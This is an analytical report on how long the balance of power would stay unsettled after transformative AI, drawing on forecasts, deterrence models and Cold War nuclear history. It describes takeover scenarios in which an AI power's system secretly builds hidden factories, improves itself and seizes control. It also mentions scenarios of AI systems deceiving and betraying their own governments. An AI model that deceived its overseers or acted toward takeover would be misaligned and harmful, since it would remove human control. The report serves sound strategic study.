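# How Long Power Would Stay Unsettled After Transformative AI, and What Would Shorten That Period

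## What the settling period is and why its length matters

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and probably faster. Several states or companies may come to control such systems at about the same time. If the systems reliably do what their controllers want, the balance of power among them could shift quickly, and more than once. The settling period begins when several such controllers exist and ends when none of them can gain much by attacking, racing ahead or breaking agreements. It can also end with one of them ruling the rest, or with a catastrophe.

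Suppose two governments and one company each own AI systems that obey them and can design weapons, break into computer networks and carry out research faster than any human staff. Call each of these owners an AI power. They can photograph one another's data centres from orbit but cannot see what the computers inside are doing. No treaty covers sabotage of a rival's training run or limits the number of autonomous weapons, and no one can be sure that this year's nuclear deterrent will still work next year. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a harsher version, in which the number of owners keeps growing and any one of them might order its system to hide, improve itself and take over. The essay compares this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far, though with only nine nuclear-armed countries.

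Companies matter here even if they have no armies. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government might buy strategic capabilities from its companies, and that rivals might assume close ties between the two where few exist. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

### The terms

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). The definition depends on AI's effect on the world, not on what it can do in a laboratory. A state could therefore own AI that beats people at most mental work, often called artificial general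 intelligence (AGI), for some time before its economy or armed forces changed much.

The scenario assumes intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave this standard definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and later called it "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers only the AI's motive, so an intent-aligned system can still misjudge a situation, and it will help with a conquest if its operator wants one. Assuming intent alignment therefore sets aside the danger that AI systems seize power for themselves, but not the danger from the people giving them orders.

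The largest advantage those people might seek is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide one. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which against a nuclear-armed rival requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They add that believing such an advantage is possible may be dangerous even if it isn't, because a government that expects a rival to threaten its survival may decide to act first.

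Whether acting first is an advantage depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defending against it. For land war, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A low ratio means conquest is cheap, and Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that this makes war far more likely. For AI powers, the relevant "territory" may be a computer network, a data centre or a fleet of missile submarines, and the ratio could differ for each.

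A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. The RAND study *Striking First* distinguishes it from a preemptive attack, which responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent. Israel's opening strike on Egypt in 1967 was preemptive, but its 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was preventive, since no Iraqi attack was near and the aim was to stop Iraq from gaining a new capability. The settling period could produce many situations like Osirak. It also makes them hard to resolve through negotiation, because the side that will be stronger next year cannot easily commit today to restraint later. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

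The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war as low in absolute terms, and finds that a state is more likely to strike to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a passage from the study saying that the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever develops AGI first.

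### Where the period starts and how it can end

The settling period starts when a second AI power appears. Until then, a single leader faces rivals who may fear it but cannot match it. The starting date will be hard to pin down, because AI capability arrives by degrees and governments will misjudge one another's. The danger could also begin earlier. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is already a serious danger if states merely expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and enduring. A full account of the risk would add the risk from those earlier years to that of the settling period.

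The period can end in dominance, in stable coexistence or in catastrophe.

Dominance means that one AI power obtains a decisive strategic advantage and keeps it. Keeping it matters because a lead that fades through diffusion (the spread of technology by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery) only changes who is ahead for a while, and the contest goes on. Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect an American lead to be temporary, because they would either catch up in AI or find strength elsewhere.

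Stable coexistence means that several powers remain and none of them has much to gain from attack, racing or cheating. It could come from cheap defense, retaliatory forces that can survive an attack, a treaty whose terms each side can check, or a common institution. A quiet year does not count if the next breakthrough would make attack, racing or cheating worthwhile again.

Catastrophe means a disaster that ends the contest by destroying the contestants or the world they were competing over. A limited war that the AI powers survive would be terrible, but it would not end the settling period.

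The settling period could end early and still end badly, because someone could gain dominance quickly, without fighting, and then keep it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) warns that AI could store and copy a regime's values, much as a written constitution preserves a text, so a government with loyal machines might last for an extremely long time. The arithmetic below counts only the chance of catastrophe, not how much people would dislike living under the winner.

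### Length and danger

A long period with little danger in any one year can carry the same total risk as a short and frightening one. The link between the two is the hazard rate, written h(t): the chance per year that catastrophe strikes at time t, given that it has not struck yet. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of getting through is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying those chances together from the start of the period to its end at time T gives the probability of survival, exp(−∫h(t)dt). The probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

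P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same expression for the risk that technology destroys civilization. When the hazard rate is constant, the integral is that rate times the number of years. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Hazard rate per year | Years | Rate × years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
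| 2% | 20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 25% | 2 | 0.50 | 39% |

(If "15% a year" means the chance over each whole year, and not a continuous rate, the second row becomes 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.)

The second row has a lower total risk than the first, although its annual hazard is more than seven times as high. Cutting the period from twenty years to two lowers total risk only if the annual hazard rises less than tenfold. At 25% a year, as in the fourth row, the shorter period is riskier.

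This matters because several ways of ending the contest early are violent or reckless. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* discusses one in which the first owner of AGI breaks into rival projects, sabotages them and then monitors the world to stop new ones. Success would greatly shorten the settling period. But the essay also says that a weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict, and that risk would come during the months the attempt was meant to make safe.

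The hazard that remains after the settling period also matters. Suppose the contest ends after two years at a hazard of 15% a year, but the new order still carries a hazard of 0.5% a year. Over twenty years the hazards sum to 0.30 plus 18 × 0.005, or 0.39, which gives a 32% chance of catastrophe. That is barely better than the 33% chance from twenty years at 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out more generally that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, so the hazard must fall toward zero and not merely stop rising.

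Nobody would know T in advance, so we can treat settlement, like catastrophe, as a random event with a constant rate, s per year. The chance that catastrophe comes first is then h/(h + s). With a hazard of 2% a year and an average wait of twenty years for settlement (s = 0.05), this chance is about 29%. With a hazard of 15% a year and an average wait of two years (s = 0.5), it is about 23%. A policy lowers this chance if it raises the rate of settlement by a larger factor than it raises the hazard.

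The formula also simplifies by treating every catastrophe as the same size. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. A large advantage for offense makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. The states do worst in between, where deterring an attack takes heavy spending on arms. So a technology that favors attack could raise the yearly chance of war while lowering the damage from each war, and a single hazard rate would capture only the first effect. The damage is less likely to fall if the technology makes it easier to attack with an engineered pathogen.

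### Calendar time and technological time

If technology speeds up, "twenty years" could mean either twenty years of calendar time or twenty years of technological time, which is as much change as twenty years used to bring. The two could differ widely after transformative AI. The best-known argument for this is the Forethought paper's claim that AI could deliver "a century in a decade".

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because efficiency gains made a model of given ability about ten times cheaper to run each year and the hardware available to run models grew about 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, its growth rate will largely determine how fast total research effort grows. Progress increases more slowly than effort, since discoveries get harder to find and researchers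 working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years needs total research effort to grow by a factor of about 600 or more over the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting larger and AI does not accelerate AI research, effort grows by a factor of ten million.

The argument needs that wide margin because drug trials and particle physics experiments are hard to speed up, and thinking cannot fully replace laboratories or factories. The paper argues that the slowest fields do not cap overall progress, which is an average across fields, and that abundant thought would make each experiment far more informative. It concludes that the compressed century is more likely than not. For the balance of power, though, the average may matter less than which fields move first.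 The paper predicts the fastest progress where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in computer science, so attacks on networks might change years before anything that needs a new shipyard.

People and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its speed. The Manhattan Project begins three months before Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led to a quite different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a good deal, but decisions would still move at the speed of human brains and official calendars. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises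 on the arrival of AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the US government would have had to bypass its usual processes. Even Sam Winter-Levy, who stresses how hard it would be for AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, discussed with Luisa Rodriguez the "windows of vulnerability" that might open before states could adapt.

How shortening a transition affects its total risk depends on whether the danger accumulates with calendar time or with the changes the transition involves. A twenty-year transition with a hazard of 2% a year has a total risk of about 33%. Completing the same transition in two years would lower that to about 4% if the danger depends on calendar time, but would leave it at about 33% if the danger depends on the changes.

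Some risk builds up over time. Missiles on alert may go off by accident in any given week, regardless of what the laboratories are doing. If all the risk is of this kind, two years at 2% a year adds up to only about 4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, and they show that moving faster through a fixed series of dangerous states reduces it, because civilization spends less time in each.

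Other danger, called transition risk, comes with each step of change. For example, the owner of a new weapon may be tempted to strike before rivals copy it. If every step carries the same risk at any speed, the total chance of catastrophe stays at 33%, but it is concentrated in two years at 20% each. If hurried governments handle each step badly enough to raise its risk by half, the sum of the yearly risks rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that doubling the pace more than doubles the danger per year.

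Trammell and Aschenbrenner are generally optimistic about faster growth. They argue that richer societies pay more for safety, so growth brings the safe era closer. According to the abstract of the later version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But their 2024 paper also gives an example in which faster growth removes any chance of survival. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ with k below 1, the total hazard is finite and civilization may survive. If k is above 1, the total is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. If the safety factor represents diplomacy, law and military procedure, all improving at their old speed, the example describes the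 fear behind the settling period quite closely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different approach and similarly finds that faster growth raises the hazard rate when nobody mitigates the risks of transformative AI.

Nobody has measured which kind of danger would dominate. The national security leaders whom Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed for OpenAI repeatedly raised deep technical uncertainty, which leaves room for radically different views of how AI will affect security. The evidence has to come from older contests, formal models, the early behavior of AI in conflict, and proposals for managing it. Three questions apply to each. How long did the unsettled period last, or would it last, in years and in rounds of technical change? How dangerous was it? What ended it, or would end it, and at what risk?

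## Two published forecasts of a short and dangerous period

Two published forecasts predict that power will stay unsettled only briefly after transformative AI, and that this period will probably end badly unless governments cooperate. The first is an August 2024 essay by Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment. The essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is mostly argument, with few numbers. The second, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, gives dates and odds, and takes two of its illustrative stories from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

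### Herd's argument

Herd expects the people who build AGI to make systems that take orders rather than systems that serve the values of humanity as a whole. He argues that people who run AGI projects tend to like power, and that obedience is also an easier target because an owner who sees the system going wrong can tell it to stop. He adds in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* that the developers may not stay in charge for long, because a government that didn't build AGI can still cite national security and take over decisions about how the company's system is used.

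The first owner then has a chance to stop everyone else. Herd expects AI to improve gradually, so he doesn't expect the first AGI to have a weapon that could disable the world's computer chips. Its owner would have to rely on the risky campaign of sabotage and surveillance described earlier. A company's executives could easily lose their nerve. Governments take more risks, and Herd thinks it naive to expect them to leave world-changing power alone. He seems to treat a government's grab for power as the median case, which fits poorly with his claim that the first AGI probably won't be used this way.

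If nobody tries, or the attempt fails, the number of owners keeps growing until one of them orders a takeover. The system would secretly build its own factories, underground or, if that isn't secret enough, away from Earth. It would make itself smarter and keep inventing weapons until it had one that worked. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win. He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do. Some of the weapons he mentions are far-fetched, such as making the Sun explode, but others are ordinary, such as drone strikes on rival data centres or faked messages that provoke nuclear launches.

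A reader asked Herd whether a hundred AGIs could keep one another in check, as countries do now. Herd answered that such a balance would be too unstable to last more than a few years. He is more hopeful about a handful of superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) controlled by a few governments. He thinks humanity could survive that, but not indefinitely unless the superintelligences find ways of cooperating that no person has thought of.

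A hypothetical example shows how the two judgments fit together. If each owner independently has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, then with five owners the chance that someone attacks is about 5% in the first year and 63% over twenty years. With a hundred owners, it is 63% in the first year and 95% within three years.

The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Another reader pointed out that each new nuclear power also joins the group that would punish an aggressor, so each owner might become less likely to attack as the number of owners grows. But the victims can punish an attacker only if they know who it was. Herd worries that an attacker could hide its role or set two rivals against each other, and with a hundred owners there would be many suspects.

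Herd hopes the first people who talk to a superhuman AGI will be alarmed enough to act together. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits of their own AGI, and use that AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. He gives no probability for this outcome and asks for help in judging how likely it is.

### Dates and odds

The "geopolitical singularity" is the period when advanced AI rapidly changes the relative power of nations. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that this period can't last long, because several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage one after another without any of them using it to make its position permanent. The author expects a stable order soon after the first superintelligence, or even before it, with about a 50% chance of one by the end of 2031. A global moratorium or mutual threats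 of sabotage might hold for a while, but the author doesn't expect them to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades.

This forecast covers when the period ends but not when it starts. If a second AI power appeared in 2029 and the order settled in 2031, the period would have lasted two years. The forecast also allows for a period of twenty or thirty years if an interim arrangement holds.

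The odds depend on what the leading project attempts and how often each kind of attempt avoids existential catastrophe, which here means the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In a unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the future. In a multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage before the end of this century. The last column below follows from the others.

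| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted, catastrophe avoided | Attempted, ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

The last column adds up to a 7/12 chance of catastrophe, or about 58%. Six-sevenths of that comes from bids for dominance. The author thinks these usually go wrong because a hurried project neglects safety, and because the winner could misuse its power. The table leaves out the case where rivals discover a bid and force it into a shared project, although this happens in one of the forecast's stories.

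Rivals might also discover a secret superintelligence project too late to stop it. After a defector revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, two years passed before foreign governments inspected it. The author suggests that a state caught building superintelligence might need to placate its rivals for only a few months.

Much of the 58% doesn't apply to AI powers whose systems obey them. In a reply to a reader, the author described the 58% outcome as AI taking over while nations try to beat one another or fail to coordinate. If we assume intent alignment, that danger is removed, but we still don't know how to divide the remaining probability.

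The simplest method, deleting the catastrophes and scaling up the other two outcomes, gives 40% unipolar and 60% multipolar. But this keeps only the cases in which nobody lost control, and in most of those the leading project sought a balance. If alignment is solved for everyone, the projects that race also keep control of their AI, so many of the forecast's catastrophes would instead become attempts by people to gain dominance. If all of these attempts succeeded, the split would be 67% unipolar and 33% multipolar. Rivals would defeat some of them, so 67% is too high if the chance of an attempt stays the same.

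The 58% also leaves out global nuclear war. The author agreed with a reader that such a war isn't an existential catastrophe, since it might set civilization back by decades or centuries before survivors faced a similar choice again. In this report's terms, it could well destroy the contestants and end the contest. The forecast gives no probability for it. But the author thinks that if intelligence chiefs told leaders that a rival was three months from superintelligence and from weapons that could disable their own nuclear forces, tensions would probably exceed the worst of the Cold War, making accidents more likely and deliberate war plausible.

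### Would the first attack win?

One reader thought Herd's essay contradicted itself. If whoever attacks first wins, the first owner of AGI could have attacked and won, so stopping its spread was feasible. But if rivals could survive that attack and rebuild, a later attacker shouldn't expect to win either.

Herd accepted the connection but replied that an attack can succeed and still be difficult. The first owners may hold back because an attack would be bloody. By the time somebody acts, the weapons may have made an attack bloodier still, and whoever orders it may be the least scrupulous of the owners.

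This answer works, but it adds a stage. The cautious early owners must find an attack too dangerous, and a later owner must find it attractive, either because weapons have improved or because the growing group now includes someone who doesn't mind the danger. Nobody attacks in between, and governments could use that time to reach an agreement. Herd doesn't estimate how long it would last.

Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in any field except biotechnology. Herd thinks attackers have this advantage because it is much easier to blow things up than to build things that can't be blown up. That may be true, but the attacker's property is vulnerable too, so a first strike wins only if it prevents retaliation or leaves the attacker somewhere safe.

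IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would find it very hard to prevent a nuclear-armed state from retaliating, partly because the state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If AI takes months or years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China by surprise, but IAPS considers this unlikely because progress has been steady.

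Several of Herd's readers hoped the AI systems themselves would help. One argued that every major power would have superhuman advice, so if war was plainly a disaster and a cooperative course was available, the advisers would tell their owners. This could prevent a war that starts from error, such as a leader overrating the chance of victory or mistaking a rival's exercise for an attack, if the leader listened. It would do less to restrain a leader who really could gain by striking first, because an honest adviser would have to confirm that. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every player can see that cooperation would be better for everyone and still have a reason to betray.

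### The attacker's dilemma

The more promising objection to Herd is that society could change attackers' incentives. Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to monitor AI hardware, makes this objection in a 2026 essay, which PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* summarizes. Many security specialists believe defenders face a dilemma because they must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues that society can put attackers in a similar position by making it likely that they will be caught, stopped before they benefit, or punished. Several powers could then coexist without a ruler above them.

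The calculation resembles one in cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell studied "covert" cheats, who break the rules only if they have a good enough chance of getting away with it. Let ε be the chance that others detect an attack, G the attacker's gain if they don't, and L the attacker's loss if they do. The expected gain is (1 − ε)G and the expected loss is εL, so a calculating attacker holds back when

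εL > (1 − ε)G

The condition can be rearranged as ε > G/(G + L). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, detection must be more than 25% likely. The other rows below use different stakes.

| Gain (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | above 50% |
| 100 | 300 | above 25% |
| 100 | 900 | above 10% |
| 10,000 | 300 | above 97% |
| 100 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

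A secret program gives others many opportunities to detect it. If it needs ten steps and each has an independent 3% chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure is about 26%, just enough to deter in the second row. Each extra employee adds to the risk, since anyone who has seen the evidence can leak it, as Edward Snowden did. Automation makes leaks less likely, however. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* raises the possibility that a heavily automated project could win a decisive advantage with very few people.

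In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. To cheat successfully, a state would have to keep its project hidden and make progress fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of doing both at less than 10%. At exactly 10%, cheating is a bad bet if the loss from failure is more than a ninth of the gain from victory.

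A reader of the scenario objected that China could gain even from a failed secret project, because the agreement would have slowed American progress in the meantime. The penalty for cheating would then have to be larger to offset that gain. The formula also assumes that states weigh costs and benefits calmly, but Cankaya accepts that some act from spite, old grievances or a mistaken view of their own interests.

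In his reply to Cankaya's essay, Herd praised the reasoning but thought it would fail once someone had superintelligence, because it assumes that victims can survive an attack and punish the attacker, and that everyone's assets stay where others can watch them. A superintelligence could move some of its factories underground or into space, expand them rapidly and strike with a weapon nobody had planned for.

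In the formula, Herd's attacker has a very small ε and a small L, and G may be enormous if the prize is control of the whole future. The table shows that even a 90% chance of detection doesn't deter an attacker when the gain is 10,000, and that no chance of detection deters one who faces no penalty.

Herd allows that Cankaya's argument might hold while the powers have AGI but not superintelligence. He doubts that this stage would last long enough for a stable balance to form, unless the powers (perhaps with their AGIs' help) agree to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long this stage would last and whether governments could extend it. An owner who wanted to hide would also have to begin before others were watching closely, since factories take time to build and rockets are easy to see.

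Better detection can also provoke an attack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, from December 2025, considers a race in which AI has automated most AI research and the leader's advantage keeps growing. If the race is predictable, or rivals can see the leader's program clearly, they will at some point realize that they must stop it now or lose everything, and they are then likely to attack. The model's other outcomes are victory for the leader and loss of control over AI. The paper doesn't estimate how long any of the three would take.

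Cankaya wants attackers to expect discovery, while in this model discovery sets off the war. Both could be right, because discovery reassures observers when a rival is keeping to an agreed limit but not when it is about to pull far ahead. Without such limits, transparency could shorten the period by bringing the war forward.

### Longer estimates

The AI Futures Project's scenario, which it offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's main complaint is that the scenario assumes the political change the plan needs to work.

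If the risk of failure were constant, a 48% risk over ten years would mean about 6.5% a year. The agreement would then have about a 27% chance of lasting twenty years and a 4% chance of lasting fifty. Its failure would probably restart the race with more capable AI on both sides, though that isn't itself a catastrophe. These figures suggest that a deal of this kind could give governments a decade or so, which they would need to use to arrange something more durable.

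In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, David Matolcsi (2026) allows for a much longer wait. He expects the world to reach stable military unipolarity, something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. A victorious country, a coalition formed by treaty, or a misaligned AI might hold it. He thinks so much will happen in the next 50 years that the present unstable situation will end at some point, quite possibly much earlier than 50 years from now. He is more confident that it will happen eventually than that it will happen within our lifetimes.

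Matolcsi's main reason is that a permanent cold war seems implausible. Hostile powers would have to keep pointing missiles at one another while they settled space and built ever more capable superintelligences, and either nobody would ever gain a decisive lead or everyone who gained one would decline to use it. This is a fair argument that the contest would end eventually, but even a small yearly chance of ending makes that nearly certain given enough time, so the argument is little help in judging whether the contest would last five years or fifty.

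Matolcsi also finds the AI Futures Project's scenarios darker than a ten-year delay would suggest. In the cooperative one, countries keep their missiles aimed at one another until very late, and the story doesn't explain how all nine nuclear powers come to disarm. Delaying superintelligence would therefore prolong the unsettled period and might not resolve it. He says the group gives a combined 40% to two scenarios in which the United States and China race at nearly full speed. Both end in what he counts as a war between the two countries, although one is a bloodless coup in which the American AI tricks China into a false deal and the Chinese AI later betrays its own government and installs a pro-American one. The group gives another 30% to a still worse scenario.

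Readers tested Matolcsi's forecast against an old one. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that the world would have either a global war or a world government by 2000, unless something quite unforeseen happened. Matolcsi thinks the prediction was overconfident but not absurd. He reads it as a claim of perhaps 90% certainty when about 50% would have been right. He thinks Russell was too confident because he had lived through decades of accelerating technological change and didn't foresee that it would slow down, or that nobody would build a reliable defense against nuclear missiles. Matolcsi expects AI to make technological change accelerate again.

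One reader answered that Russell expected an atomic war as soon as Russia had a considerable store of bombs, so his fear hadn't depended on new weapons. Matolcsi agreed that Russell had been "pretty wrong" and offered a further explanation. In the 1950s politicians on both sides talked about nuclear war as something they could win, but over time they stopped believing it. He thinks they could learn this because the basic military situation stayed the same for so long. Leaders of AI powers might have to learn the same thing about weapons that change every year.

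## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1972

Historians know more about the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union than about any other contest that resembles a settling period. In the 1950s either side might have gained from striking first, but by the early 1970s neither could. How long this change took depends on which event marks its end.

| Date | Event | Years since the first test |
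|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb | 0 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests one | 4 |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb (the Soviet Union follows in 1955) | 7 |
| November 1960 | An American submarine begins the first patrol with nuclear missiles | 15 |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 17 |
| June and August 1963 | Hotline agreement and partial test ban | 18 |
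| July 1968 | Countries begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 |
| May 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 27 |

The hotline was a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The test ban outlawed nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The ABM Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the other's retaliation.

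It therefore took about 4 years for a second nuclear power to appear, 15 for one side to have a second-strike force (one able to retaliate after a first attack) that an enemy had little hope of destroying, and 27 for the two sides to agree on limits. The settling period starts when the second power appears, so the last two figures become 11 and 23 years. The 11-year figure is too short for the rivalry as a whole, because the Soviet Union had no comparable submarine fleet until the late 1960s.

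### Four years alone

While the American monopoly lasted, officials in Washington wanted to know when it would end. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, which ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project to build the first bombs, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five years from 1946. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eleven months later, in August 1949.

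Groves was confident because his organization controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and the shortage did slow the Soviet project. But he did not account for how hard Stalin could push a ruined economy, and he seems to have ignored the spies inside his own project, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did. Many people kept predicting "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, and they rarely explained whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a force that could reach American cities.

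The monopoly also gave the United States less military advantage than it seemed to. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists two American bombs for 1945, nine for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, according to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could ready two a day, so preparing the 1948 stockpile would have taken about 25 days. General Curtis LeMay ordered a mock attack when he took over Strategic Air Command late that year. In 303 bombing runs, the typical miss was 10,100 feet, beyond the effective radius of a Hiroshima-sized bomb.

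American planners meanwhile thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or as little as two. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee thought the attack would not break the public's will to fight and might even strengthen it.

So the United States had a nuclear monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would invite more pressure. Avey sees the same caution in the Berlin blockade of 1948. Soviet forces cut the land routes to the city's western sectors but made few preparations for a wider war, and Stalin accepted defeat when American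 and British aircraft kept the city supplied.

### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted a preventive war before the US nuclear monopoly ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that the idea reached President Truman. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the United States to be ready to attack before a potential enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to Truman with this advice in brackets, noting that so large a change was for him to decide. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for paying "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

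The strategist Bernard Brodie later described the supporters of preventive war as a small but earnest minority. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay "A 'Wasting Asset'" is the standard study, found this kind of thinking surprisingly widespread until late 1954. Both could be right if many officials worried that the United States was losing its nuclear advantage but few were prepared to recommend a date for war.

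A shortage of bombs explains much of the United States' restraint before 1950. While it was the only nuclear power, it had too few bombs to win quickly. By the time it had hundreds (299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, by the Energy Department's count), the Soviet Union had some too. There may never have been a year when an American attack would have been both decisive and safe.

But the restraint continued after the shortage ended. Holloway notes that some senior officers still considered preventive war realistic in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons and would have had trouble delivering them to America. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, dismissing it as ridiculous and unthinkable, according to an August 1954 newspaper report, *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon,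 ranks moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason the United States never exploited its monopoly. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan, who argued that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler. Kennan's argument mattered because a preventive attack makes sense only to someone who thinks a later war is likely.

In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* set out four courses: carry on as before, retreat into isolation, go to war, or rearm quickly. It recommended rearming rather than war, although it estimated that the Soviet Union would be capable of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. It also stated that the United States was not prepared to take the milder step of using its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements.

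As Trachtenberg (1999) explains in *Making Grand Strategy*, NSC 68 called for enough strength to push Soviet power back without fighting, and its chief author, Paul Nitze, accepted "increased risks of general war" to get there. On this account, the most ambitious American policy failed partly because slow arms production meant that rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954, Eisenhower's government had settled for defending what it held.

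### Hydrogen bombs and false lessons

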